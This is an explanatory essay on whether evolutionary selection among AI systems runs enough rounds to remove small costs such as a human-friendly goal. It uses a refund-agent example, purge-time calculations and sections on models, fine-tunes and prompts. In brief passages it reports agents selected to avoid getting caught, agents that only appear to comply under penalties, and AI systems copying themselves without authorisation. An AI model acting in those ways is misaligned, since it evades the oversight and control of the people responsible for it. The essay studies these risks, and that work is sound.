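# Does selection among AI systems get enough rounds to remove small costs before conditions change?

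## What is the question, and why does the number of rounds matter?

Some AI systems spread more widely than others. Developers release new versions and retire old ones, companies imitate designs that sell, and users keep the agents that serve them well and drop the rest. When systems differ in a lasting trait that affects how often people copy or keep them, they undergo selection in roughly the biologist's sense. Writers on AI safety, philosophy and evolutionary biology disagree about how small a disadvantage this selection can remove. Would it remove a trait that makes a system only slightly less successful before conditions changed?

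The disagreement matters because of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very capable machine's final goal could therefore be human welfare, paperclips, or something no person would think worth having.

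In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If an alien offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Under the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips would have no more trouble than they would.

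### The competitive argument

Both forms of the thesis concern which agents are possible, not the proportions in which agents with different goals will exist after years of competition. The competitive argument is about those proportions. Suppose that carrying a goal adds some overhead, such as memory to store it, computation to check plans against it, or profitable actions declined because of it. If the goal doesn't help the agent do its work, a rival without it does slightly more for the same money. People therefore copy the rival slightly more often, and over time it displaces the agent with the goal. The weak thesis would still hold for possible minds, but it would be a poor guide to the minds that actually exist. The overhead would challenge the strong thesis more directly, because that thesis denies that there is any such extra difficulty.

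An agent can avoid much of the overhead by working hard at its task as a means to another goal. For example, a machine that wants paperclips has good reason to be an excellent bookkeeper now if it expects to make more paperclips later, once it has customers and money. The remaining cost is that of keeping the goal in reserve, which may be very small. The argument therefore applies to such agents only if selection can remove very small costs.

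People draw opposite conclusions from the selection argument. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that strange agents are possible, but rejects the idea that the systems people actually build will become radically capable while keeping a crude and misaligned goal. On that reading, selection is reassuring. But concern for human beings can also be an overhead, and if it is, a process that removes useless goals would remove that concern too.

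The competitive argument is easy to confuse with a more sweeping view. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor reconstructs from the philosopher Nick Land a "diagonality thesis" that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She objects that the standard formal accounts of ideal agency leave the agent's utility function open, so they don't force convergence. The competitive argument doesn't depend on such convergence and requires only rivals, copying and a cost.

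### A running example and its vocabulary

Suppose two versions of an AI agent handle refund requests for online shops. One uses 1% of its computing budget to check whether its actions might harm wildlife, a concern its task doesn't require. The other is identical except that it skips the check and uses that 1% to process refunds. Shops buy more copies of whichever version clears more requests per dollar.

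The agent with the check is the *costly variant* and the agent without it is the *lean variant*. A *round of selection* is one cycle in which someone copies, keeps or drops variants at different rates because of a heritable difference between them. Here, each round of purchasing is one round of selection. The *relative cost*, s, is the fraction by which the trait lowers the rate at which its carriers are copied or kept each round. If a 1% loss of computing lowers the copying rate by 1%, then s = 0.01.

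That last "if" may not hold. Shops may not notice a 1% difference in speed, in which case s is smaller than 0.01 and perhaps zero. In a market where the top-ranked agent takes nearly every order, the same 1% difference could reduce a slower agent's sales by far more than 1%. An engineer can measure the computing budget, but s depends on what buyers do.

If the cost s is 0.01 and the two variants start in equal numbers, there are 990 costly agents for every 1,000 lean ones after one round, 904 after ten and 366 after a hundred. To *purge* the costly variant is to reduce it to a chosen small share of the population, such as 1%. The number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so it rises from hundreds for a cost of one part in a hundred to hundreds of thousands for a cost of one part in a hundred thousand.

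An *epoch* is a series of rounds in which selection favours the same variants. (This is unrelated to the machine-learning term for one pass through the training data.) If a regulator began fining shops whose agents ignored wildlife, the epoch that favoured the lean variant would end, whether or not selection had finished removing the others.

### Hendrycks's generation count

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that there will be enough rounds. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. He argues that AI systems will meet all three. In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous companies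 tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to do better and to spread.

Biological selection often takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably. Hendrycks replies that what counts is "the number of generations that pass", rather than absolute time. Human generations take decades, while several AI generations might fit into a few minutes, and "millions or billions" could pass within one human lifetime. In a popular version, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he adds that biologists have observed meaningful evolutionary change in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and that AIs could adapt faster than flies.

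The principle is sound, and in the refund example it doesn't matter whether a round lasts a second or a year. But the fruit flies give less support to the claim that selection removes *small* costs. Ten rounds at s = 0.01 reduce the costly variant from 50% of the population to about 47.5%, which an observer could easily miss. Visible change in ten generations suggests differences in success much larger than 1%.

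A million generations in an eighty-year life means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. Hendrycks gives these figures as part of a scenario he labels hypothetical and speculative, not as a measurement of the AI industry. They apply to a stage of the scenario where AI systems run the development of further AI systems and modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

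*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the MIT economists Lo and Zhao (2026), gives a count closer to present practice. It models almost exactly the refund agents' situation, in which one kind of AI instance gives up a fraction of its resources to provide a service to humans and its rival puts all of its resources into replication. It counts each cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, as one AI generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

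At that pace, an eighty-year life contains between 80 and 320 rounds. Among the refund agents, 80 rounds would leave 448 costly agents for every 1,000 lean ones, 320 rounds would leave 40, and a million rounds would leave none. Whether selection removes a cost as small as one part in a hundred thousand depends almost entirely on which count is right. After 320 rounds there would still be 997 costly agents for every 1,000 lean ones, while after a million there would be about one for every 22,000.

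### Four premises

Getting from "many generations will pass" to "small costs will disappear" takes four premises.

1. The cost is heritable. Copies of the costly variant go on carrying the overhead, and copies of the lean variant go on lacking it.
2. The rounds are real rounds of selection. In each one, the overhead makes a difference to which variant spreads.
3. The cost keeps its sign long enough. The trait remains a disadvantage until the purge is complete.
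4. Nobody controls copying in order to keep the trait.

Hendrycks thinks heritability, the resemblance between successive generations, is easy to achieve in AI. Developers copy old systems, modify them, or reuse their architectures and training data, and he holds that some similarity between successive systems is enough. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute how effective this similarity makes selection. They argue that natural selection works best when lineages stay separate and change comes in small steps. AI developers share improvements across lineages and sometimes replace entire designs, and both practices weaken selection.

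Hendrycks also expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, and he treats this imitation as one of the ways successful traits spread. That seems right for a large advantage. It is less clear for a 1% overhead, because a company that copies a rival's successful agent may copy the wildlife check too, and a redesign may drop the check for reasons unrelated to that overhead, even if the new system resembles the old one in other ways.

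Researchers disagree about what counts as a round. Hendrycks bases his high figures on how fast software can copy and change itself, while Lo and Zhao count only completed cycles of training and deployment. A program that edits itself a thousand times in an hour has gone through a thousand rounds only if, at each edit, versions with and without the overhead competed and the overhead affected the outcome.

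The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels lean towards the view that AI systems could evolve fast. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, warns that AI systems open to Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". The announcement says that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Both abilities would speed up change, but neither adds a round of selection by itself, since a designer can improve an agent a hundred times without comparing it with a leaner rival.

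Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a reproducible way to determine when a deployment has become evolvable enough to warrant regulatory control. Without a measure of this kind, a claim about how many rounds have passed is hard to check.

Hendrycks describes evolutionary forces as applying pressure continually, though he also remarks that most real environments keep changing. Lo and Zhao challenge the premise that selection always pushes a trait in the same direction. In their model, a shared failure, such as an attack on common infrastructure, occasionally strikes every instance of a lineage at once, and humans then choose which instances to restore. If people prefer those that have served them, the trait that was a disadvantage in ordinary rounds determines which instances survive the failure.

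Suppose that people always restore the costly variant and never the lean one, that no system can restore itself, and that people give no rewards in ordinary rounds. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, the share of costly behaviour that selection favours is then the chance of a failure per round divided by the cost, up to a maximum of 100%. With a 1% cost, a failure chance of 0.5% per round would sustain an even mixture, and any chance above 1% would favour the costly behaviour outright. These assumptions favour the costly behaviour as much as possible. The effect shrinks or disappears if people sometimes restore the lean variant or if AI systems are more self-sufficient. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not as forecasts.

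The premise that there is no protective control is the most openly disputed. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could thwart natural selection, but he thinks it would have to be of an unprecedented kind, because competition between companies and between states rewards whoever hands more decisions to AI with less oversight. Boudry and Friederich answer that developers choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose among dogs, and can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

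Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a *breeder* scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. In a 2026 commentary, Boudry argued that they had overstated how near the dangerous kind of evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even while humans remain in charge, because breeders will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation. They say this is not yet a product of evolution, but they think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

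Fairly mild control would in principle be enough to offset a small cost. In Lo and Zhao's simplest case, with perfect evaluation and no shocks, a penalty on the lean variant protects the costly one as soon as the penalty exceeds the cost. A 2% handicap for refund agents without the wildlife check would therefore reverse the direction of selection. When evaluators make mistakes, very strong penalties can instead favour agents that only appear to comply. Once the penalty ends, the cost again puts agents with the check at a disadvantage.

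The premises about rounds and control are also in tension. Hendrycks gets his highest counts by imagining AI systems that build their successors with little human involvement, whereas Lo and Zhao's count of at most a few hundred rounds in a lifetime is for an industry in which people still train and release the systems. Anyone who relies on millions of rounds therefore seems to be assuming that people have already largely lost control of copying. The possible exception is automated search, in which people set the criteria once and software runs the rounds at its own speed.

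## How many rounds does it take to remove a small cost?

We can calculate the length of a purge by multiplying the odds of the costly variant by the same factor each round. Suppose 99 of every 100 refund agents run the wildlife check and one doesn't, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the costly variant. In each round, shops copy the costly variant at 1 − s times the lean variant's rate. Overall market growth doesn't change the odds, because it multiplies the numbers of both variants equally. One round therefore multiplies the odds by 1 − s, and n rounds multiply them by (1 − s)ⁿ.

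Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into repeated subtraction. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the costly variant's share divided by the lean variant's share. They fall by the same amount every round, −ln(1 − s), which for small costs is almost exactly s. A 1% cost lowers them by 0.01005 per round and a 10% cost by 0.105. The length of the purge is the total fall required, divided by the fall per round:

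rounds ≈ (starting log-odds − final log-odds) / s

A share of 99% corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, a share of 50% to zero, and a share of 1% to about −4.6. Going from 99% to 1% therefore requires a fall of 9.2, and going from 50% to 1% requires half of that. With the exact fall per round, the rule gives these figures:

| Relative cost per round (s) | Rounds from 99% to 1% | Rounds from 50% to 1% |
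|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 44 |
| 1% | 914 | 457 |
| 0.1% | 9,186 | 4,593 |
| 0.001% | about 919,000 | about 460,000 |

People often shorten the rule to "about 1/s rounds", which scales correctly with s but badly understates how long a purge takes. After 1/s rounds the log-odds have fallen by 1, so the odds are a little over a third of what they were. A costly variant that began with half the market still has about 27% of it, and one that began with 99% still has about 97%. The full purge takes about 4.6/s rounds in the first case and 9.2/s in the second.

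The costly agents' share doesn't fall at a steady pace. *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment* (Uecker and Hermisson, 2011) gives the expected change in a favoured variant's share over a short time as s multiplied by its share and by its rival's share. With a 1% cost and an even split, the lean variant gains about a quarter of a percentage point per round. When it has only 1% of the market, it gains about a hundredth of a point, because there are so few lean agents to copy. The change slows again when few costly agents remain to be replaced.

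A variant with a 1% cost takes 239 rounds to fall from a 99% share to 90%, another 437 to reach 10%, and another 239 to reach 1%. Someone who watched only the first 200 rounds would see its share fall from 99% to 93% and might conclude that the check was harmless, even though the same 1% cost applied in every round.

The choice of 1% as the endpoint matters less than the size of s, but it still matters. Each tenfold reduction below 1% takes about 2.3/s more rounds, or roughly 230 when s is 1%. In a population of a billion agents, 1% is ten million agents, and reducing that to a handful would take well over a thousand more rounds.

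The same rule gives the smallest cost that selection can remove in a given number of rounds. If systems with the cost start at a 99% share, that cost is roughly 9.2 divided by the number of rounds. Lo and Zhao's pace of AI development allows at most 320 rounds in an eighty-year life, enough to remove a cost of just under 3%.

### When the lean variant starts as a single copy

The table's first column starts with one lean agent in every hundred, but a new design may start much rarer. If one shop removes the wildlife check from one agent in a population of N, the costly variant's log-odds start at about ln N, and the purge takes about (ln N + 4.6)/s rounds. At a cost of 1%, that means 1,144 rounds in a population of a thousand, 1,832 in a population of a million and 2,519 in a population of a billion. A growing variant multiplies its numbers, so each thousandfold increase takes the same time,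 and making the population a thousand times larger adds only about 687 rounds.

These figures assume that the single lean agent's line survives long enough to spread, but it usually dies out. At a cost of 1%, a lean agent leaves on average about 1.01 copies for every one that a costly agent leaves. How many copies a particular agent leaves depends far more on luck, such as whether its shop closes or a manager happens to choose another product. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single new variant with a small advantage s survives these early chance losses with a probability of about 2s. Uecker and Hermisson recover his result as a special case of a more general formula, in which the multiple of s depends on how random reproduction is.

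By Haldane's figure, 98 of every 100 lean agents that start alone with a 1% advantage die out before they spread, as do 998 of every 1,000 with a 0.1% advantage. Small costs are therefore hard to remove because most lean agents die out and the survivors spread slowly. If someone produced a new lean agent once every ten rounds, the average wait for one that spread would be 500 rounds at a cost of 1% and 5,000 at 0.1%.

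Surviving lineages get a head start, which shortens the removal somewhat. The number of lean agents grows by about 1% a round when averaged over all lineages, including those that die out. Only 2% of lineages last, so the survivors must, on average, be about fifty times larger than steady 1% growth would have made them. This takes a little under 400 rounds off the figures for a single copy, though the time still grows with the logarithm of the population.

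A developer can skip most of this stage by releasing many copies at once. If 200 lean agents survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one lineage lasts is about 98%. But independence is doubtful for software, because one company can withdraw all 200 copies with a single decision, whereas 200 bacteria rarely die at once from the same cause. If the copies survive or fail together, they protect the lean variant little more than one copy would.

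### When the advantage varies from round to round

The rule above assumes that s is the same in every round. Lo and Zhao prove a version for a cost that becomes a benefit in some rounds. Their main results assume that the AI population already has the mixture of behaviour that selection favours, and they check in an appendix how long the population would take to reach it.

The appendix still includes occasional shared failures, or shocks, after which people choose which AI instances to restore. The probability of a shock is the same in every generation, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Each type of AI spends a fixed fraction of its activity helping humans. A finite number of types are present from the start, and their behaviour passes unchanged from one generation to the next.

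A type's growth rate in this model is the average logarithm of the factor by which its numbers change in a generation. Lo and Zhao show that, in the long run, the log of one type's numbers relative to another's changes per generation by the difference between their growth rates, which corresponds to s. If the best type starts with a fraction z₀ of a rival's numbers, its expected time to catch up is at least ln(1/z₀) divided by that difference. For a type outnumbered 99 to 1 with a growth advantage of 0.01, the bound is about 460 generations, in line with the table's figure for half of a purge from 99%.

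The bound is a minimum because relative numbers can jump. The shock that brings the best type level with its rival usually carries it some way past, and on average that extra distance takes extra generations. The bound also covers only the time until the two types are equally common. In the 99-to-1 case, reducing the rival to 1% would take about as long again.

One of Lo and Zhao's examples shows how much noise the shocks introduce. Shocks come in 5% of generations, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, people restore only instances that helped, and AI systems can't restore themselves. Selection then favours a type that helps half the time. A rival that helps a quarter of the time gains about 2.6% on the favoured type in each normal generation, but in each shock the favoured type doubles its numbers relative to the rival. On average the favoured type gains about 0.01 per generation,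 which is almost exactly the advantage a type would get from avoiding a 1% cost.

Over 200 generations, that average advantage should leave the best type about seven times as numerous as the rival, if they started in equal numbers. But ten shocks in 200 generations is only an average. About one time in five there are seven or fewer, and the rival is still ahead at the end. The best type wins eventually, because its steady advantage grows in proportion to the number of generations while the random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. But a few hundred generations are too few to rely on this when the advantage is this small and the shocks are this rare.

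Lo and Zhao also simulate what happens when people stop controlling which systems spread. They start with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from never helping to always helping. For 40 generations they cut the replication of unhelpful activity by 30% and let people reward helpful systems. Then they remove both measures and follow the population through 500 random sequences of shocks, for each of three combinations of shock frequency, cost and accuracy of human restoration.

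In all three cases, the average share of helpful activity stays at or above 87% during the first 50 generations after control ends. The long-run shares under selection are far lower, at 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time for the population to come within five percentage points of its long-run share ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao convert to 12 to 45 human generations.

These times are long partly because selection weakens as a population nears the mixture it favours, where small departures barely reduce growth. In the example with 5% shocks, the type that helps half the time has a growth advantage of 0.01 over the type that helps a quarter of the time. Its advantage over a type that helps 55% of the time is only about 0.00025, forty times smaller.

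The refund agents lack that protection because no amount of checking benefits them, so the best amount is none. Their situation is like one in which humans restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike after a shock, so the shock favors neither. With a 1% cost and shocks in 5% of generations, Lo and Zhao's bound for a lean type outnumbered 99 to 1 is 481 generations. This is slightly more than the simple rule's 457 because neither type gains on the other in the one generation in twenty that has a shock.

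The medians of 600 to 2,200 are therefore poor estimates of how long a 1% overhead would last. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration, and the medians measure the time taken to approach a mixture, whereas the simple rule gives the time taken to remove a trait. The medians do show that a trait favoured during a period of control can remain common long after selection turns against it, even when every leaner competitor is already present.

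### How slowly markets remove mistaken investors

Since the 1950s, economists have studied the closely related question of whether better-informed investors gradually take the wealth of those with mistaken beliefs. An investor's share of total wealth corresponds to a variant's share of the population, and the cost of a mistake is how much it slows the growth of the investor's wealth.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. When all investors have the same preferences, the market eventually eliminates those with wrong beliefs. But when Yan calibrated the model, he found this process "excessively slow". Selection that slow can't explain why any particular market should be free of mistaken investors.

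Easley and Yang model a similar case in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*. Their investor has correct beliefs but minds losses more than he values equal gains, so he avoids shares. In economies calibrated to realistic values, he eventually loses out to an otherwise similar investor without that aversion, but after 100 years he still has, on average, more than half of his initial share of wealth. If he began with half of all wealth, his aversion has an annual cost of at most about 1.1%, and at that rate his share would take more than 400 years to fall to 1%.

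The investor who chooses to stay out of the stock market loses his influence much sooner than his wealth, because the other investor sets the price of risk almost from the start. An AI variant could likewise lose its influence while it was still common. For instance, shops might keep the agents with the wildlife check but give them only trivial refunds to handle, and counting copies would not reveal that change.

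Mistaken beliefs can persist for so long because the loss from a small error tends to be proportional to the square of the error. Suppose two traders repeatedly bet on a fair coin, each dividing their wealth between heads and tails according to the probabilities they believe in. A trader who puts the chance of heads at 60% loses about 2% per round relative to one who correctly puts it at 50%, and falls from half of their combined wealth to 1% in about 225 rounds. If the first trader instead puts it at 51%, the error is a tenth as large, but the relative loss is only 0.02% per round, and the same fall takes about 23,000 rounds.

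*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the same relation as a limit on a trader's error. The largest error with which a trader can keep a share of the market against a competitor who learns shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit is about a tenth as large in a market that runs a hundred times longer. Any fixed error eventually makes the trader's share vanish, but a trader whose beliefs are only slightly off may keep a significant share for some time.

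Small mistakes lead to much larger losses in some other markets. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden argue in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (2013) that earlier work found mild losses because it considered economies with a single risky asset. In their calibration with many assets, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years. That is roughly 11% a year if spread evenly, ten times the figure implied by Easley and Yang's example. One plausible reason is that an investor with many assets can misallocate money in each of them, and the losses add up.

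A flaw that puts an AI refund agent at a 0.1% disadvantage on one kind of task may put it at a far larger disadvantage if the flaw affects every task and the losses accumulate. An engineer therefore can't infer a small selection coefficient, s, from a small flaw.

Yan's other main result covers investors who differ in preferences as well as beliefs. An investor's survival then depends on a combination of how accurate his beliefs are, how patient he is and how much he dislikes risk. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market. Easley and Yang found much the same for loss aversion. A two percent difference in the patience parameter is enough for the loss-averse investor to win in the long run, because he saves more.

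The s in the rule is therefore the net difference between two whole competitors, and it equals the cost of a single trait only when they are otherwise identical. If the refund agent with the wildlife check also completed 2% more refunds per dollar for an unrelated reason, it would spread through the market about as fast as the check alone would have removed it.

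## What counts as a round for AI systems, and how many are there in a year?

Reducing a trait with a 1% cost from 99% of the population to 1% takes 914 rounds, which could take more than a century or less than two months, depending on how often rounds happen. Rounds are harder to count for AI systems than for fruit flies because AI systems change in several ways at once. Developers release new models, other people train those models further, companies edit the instructions and tools around them, and servers start and stop copies all day.

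Such an event is a round of selection for a particular trait only if it meets three conditions:

1. The population contains variants that differ in the trait.
2. Copies inherit the difference.
3. People or software copy or keep the variants at different rates because of the difference.

Each condition can fail among the refund agents. If every agent on the market runs the wildlife check, a shop that buys a hundred more doesn't change the check's share. If engineers decide from scratch for each product whether to include the check, the success of a lean agent doesn't make the next product more likely to be lean. And if shops choose agents by brand, the lean variant doesn't gain share by clearing more refunds.

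*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) defines a generation of AI systems as one cycle of improving a model or agent. It distinguishes selection among existing variants from learned improvements that later models inherit, and only selection among variants counts as a round.

The third condition requires a measure of how much people copy or keep a system. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a theoretical paper on companies that employ AI agents, distinguishes a system's fitness from its performance. Fitness includes how often an organisation uses the system, how much computing power the organisation gives it and how many users adopt it. Performance includes accuracy, speed and output per unit of computing. The two can diverge, for instance when a company limits its most powerful system for fear of losing control. The wildlife check lowers an agent's performance, but selection acts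 against the check only if it also lowers the agent's fitness.

Harré describes selection with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, selection changes the average value of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If every agent has the check, or if the check doesn't affect how often an agent is copied, the covariance is zero and the share of agents with the check stays the same, however many agents people copy. This form assumes that copies inherit the trait perfectly, which AI developers don't guarantee.

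### Frontier model releases

One way to measure the pace of competition among frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is to count how often a new one takes the lead. Jaeho Lee of the research organisation Epoch AI did this in *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), using a capabilities index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

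If every change of lead counts as a round, there are about 7.4 rounds a year, and the 914 rounds needed to remove a 1% cost take about 123 years. An eighty-year life contains about 590 rounds at this rate, compared with at most 320 at Lo and Zhao's pace. In 590 rounds, selection can remove a cost of about 1.6%, but not one of 1%.

The count is only a proxy, and it may be too high. Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of lead, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.00 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.29, but the uncertainty range around each score was more than eleven points wide. Old scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and models, so a small revision could add an eighteenth change of lead or remove one of the seventeen.

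The count may also be too low, because a model can win customers without topping a ranking. The index covers 168 models released in the three and a half years after January 2023. If each release were a round, there would be about 48 rounds a year, and 914 rounds would take 19 years. This would overcount rounds, because models on sale at the same time often compete within one round.

Neither figure shows that the three conditions hold. The index measures performance, so it doesn't show whether users moved to the new leader. Some changes of lead happen within one company, as when OpenAI's o1 took first place from its o1-mini in December 2024. Successive leaders also differ in many ways at once, and the ranking doesn't record which leaders carried an unnecessary value. If all 17 had carried the same overhead, its share among the leaders would have stayed at 100%.

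New versions within one company's range arrive at a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had released five successors by the end of May 2026. A trait could pass on or disappear at each of those steps. For a step to be a round as well, customers or the company would have to choose between versions that differed in the trait. (A developer also makes a great many small adjustments while training a single model, but there the developer sets the criterion.)

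### Fine-tuned descendants of open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually for a narrower task. Someone else can then fine-tune the result. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the models produced by repeated fine-tuning as a tree, in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent. Fine-tuning is the most direct form of inheritance among AI models because the new model starts from its parent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.

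Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. The deepest lineages have nearly 40 generations. Such a lineage would have gained about 12 generations a year if it developed over the whole period from March 2022, when the site began recording creation dates, to summer 2025, or about 40 if it developed in a single year. At those rates, 914 generations would take between 23 and 76 years.

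Many model family trees are broad and shallow, with a popular base model and many direct descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants, but its family spans only five generations. Eighteen of them are direct descendants, and 13 of those are quantizations, meaning compressed versions of the same model. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

A family of 147 models can therefore contain very few rounds. The tree records which models people built on, but not why. Someone might have chosen one of those two Granite models for its task or its size, in which case a 1% overhead wouldn't have affected the choice.

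### What carries a value from one model to the next?

Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and documents that developers attach to their models to see what descendants inherit. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of cases and different tasks, such as translation or text generation, in 23%. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random copying errors would make them resemble their parent more. Developers seem to change the descendants of a model in similar directions.

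Model documentation is an example of a feature that takes effort to produce and shrinks without any selection. A parent's model card, which explains what a model is for and what its risks are, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that suggests automatic generation. The cards became shorter within a single step of copying because developers wrote less. This would have happened even if every model had left the same number of descendants.

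Labels are weak evidence of a model's values. An uploader can change a licence in seconds, whereas a model's concern for wildlife would be in its parameters. Fine-tuning that model on refund requests might preserve, weaken or erase the concern. Laufer and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, so their figures of 15% and 23% are not estimates of how often a value disappears.

A value can also pass between models that don't share parameters. A developer can train a new model on an older model's outputs (distillation) or reuse the documents that shaped the older model, such as written examples of how an assistant should treat animals. A tree of declared parents misses both routes. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many models may be related without a recorded link. For example, they treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because the site lists each as a base model.

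Distillation may not reliably pass on a value that rarely affects behaviour. If only one refund request in ten thousand involves wildlife, the older model's outputs will contain few examples of concern for wildlife, and the new model may not learn it unless some less visible pattern in the outputs carries it. Reused training documents could have the opposite effect. A company might copy a rival's agent that lacks the concern, then train the concern back in because its standard training documents include examples of it.

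Small errors in inheritance matter a lot when the cost is also small. Suppose the wildlife check has no cost, but 1% of copies lose it in each generation and none regain it. Its share falls from 99% to 1% in about 457 generations, half the time selection needs to remove a 1% cost. Now suppose the check costs 1% and copies never lose it, but developers restore it to 0.5% of the agents that lack it in each round. Its share settles at 50%, where developers restore the check as fast as selection removes it. If they restored it to 1% of those agents, it would spread to the whole population despite its cost.

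If models' values changed as often as their licences do, a 1% disadvantage would hardly affect how common a value became. That would depend mainly on which values developers tended to add or remove. The accuracy with which models inherit values therefore matters as much as the number of generations, but we can't determine it from the Hugging Face data.

### Revisions of prompts and tools

An AI agent consists of a model, its instructions, its stored memories and its software tools. Rana and Singh count all of these as potentially heritable, since an agent's successor can keep its prompt, memories or tools. Editing a prompt takes much less compute than training a model, so rounds of selection on prompts could be far more frequent. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

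Frequent revision doesn't guarantee frequent selection. *Contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase show signs of AI uplift* (2026), by Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI, examines changes to the software of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The share of working days on which collaborators merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, which suggests that people are making large changes more often. But a change to a shared codebase replaces the previous version, and it creates a round only if someone compares the two and could keep either.

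A company could create rounds by running refund agents with and without the wildlife check side by side. Each evening it would compare their refunds per dollar and give more of the next day's requests to the better variant. If the cost of the check lowered the relative share of requests going to agents that run it by 1% a day, 914 rounds would take 2.5 years. If the same reduction happened every hour, they would take 38 days. Both timings are hypothetical, since neither the Codex figures nor Rana and Singh's proposal shows how often companies make such comparisons.

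### Running copies of one agent

Stopping and starting identical copies of an agent can't change the share of any trait, even if a company starts a million of them in an afternoon. If a single leaner agent appears later, it will take somewhat longer to replace the others because the population is larger.

The same is true when agents do the copying. For example, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a self-copying model that had inheritance and variation before its creators had observed any selection.

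If the copies do differ, selection can still be slower than copying, because every running agent needs computing power and a company has a limited amount. Suppose a company has room for 10,000 refund agents and is already running that many. Copying a lean agent may take a second, but the new copy can't run until someone shuts another agent down. The number of rounds then depends on how often the company reassigns places according to performance. There are 365 rounds a year if it does this every night, but only one if it waits until an annual contract ends.

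Selection is also slower when the company reassigns less of its capacity each night. Suppose it fills only a tenth of its places according to performance and leaves the other agents running. A 1% cost then lowers the costly variant's odds by only about 0.1% a night, and the variant takes about 9,200 nights, or 25 years, to fall from 99% of the agents to 1%.

The table compares the four levels for a 1% cost, assuming that every event in it is a full round.

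| Level | Possible rounds in a year | Time for 914 rounds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model releases | 7.4 | about 123 years | median time at the top of Epoch AI's index |
| Fine-tuned open models | 12 to 40 | 76 to 23 years | deepest Hugging Face lineages, with an assumed duration |
| Prompts and tools | 365 | 2.5 years | assumed daily comparison |
| Running copies | 8,760 | 38 days | assumed hourly reassignment |

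Hendrycks's generations of a few minutes would be faster still. At one round a minute, 914 rounds would take about 15 hours.

Which row applies depends partly on where the trait is. If the wildlife check is an instruction in a prompt, a company can test agents with and without it every day. If the concern is in the model's parameters and no prompt can switch it off, daily comparisons of prompts don't select against it, because every version carries it. Removing it then requires a different model, so the slower counts for releases or fine-tuned descendants apply. Adding the four rows would therefore overstate the number of rounds any one trait goes through.

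### A proposal to measure evolvability

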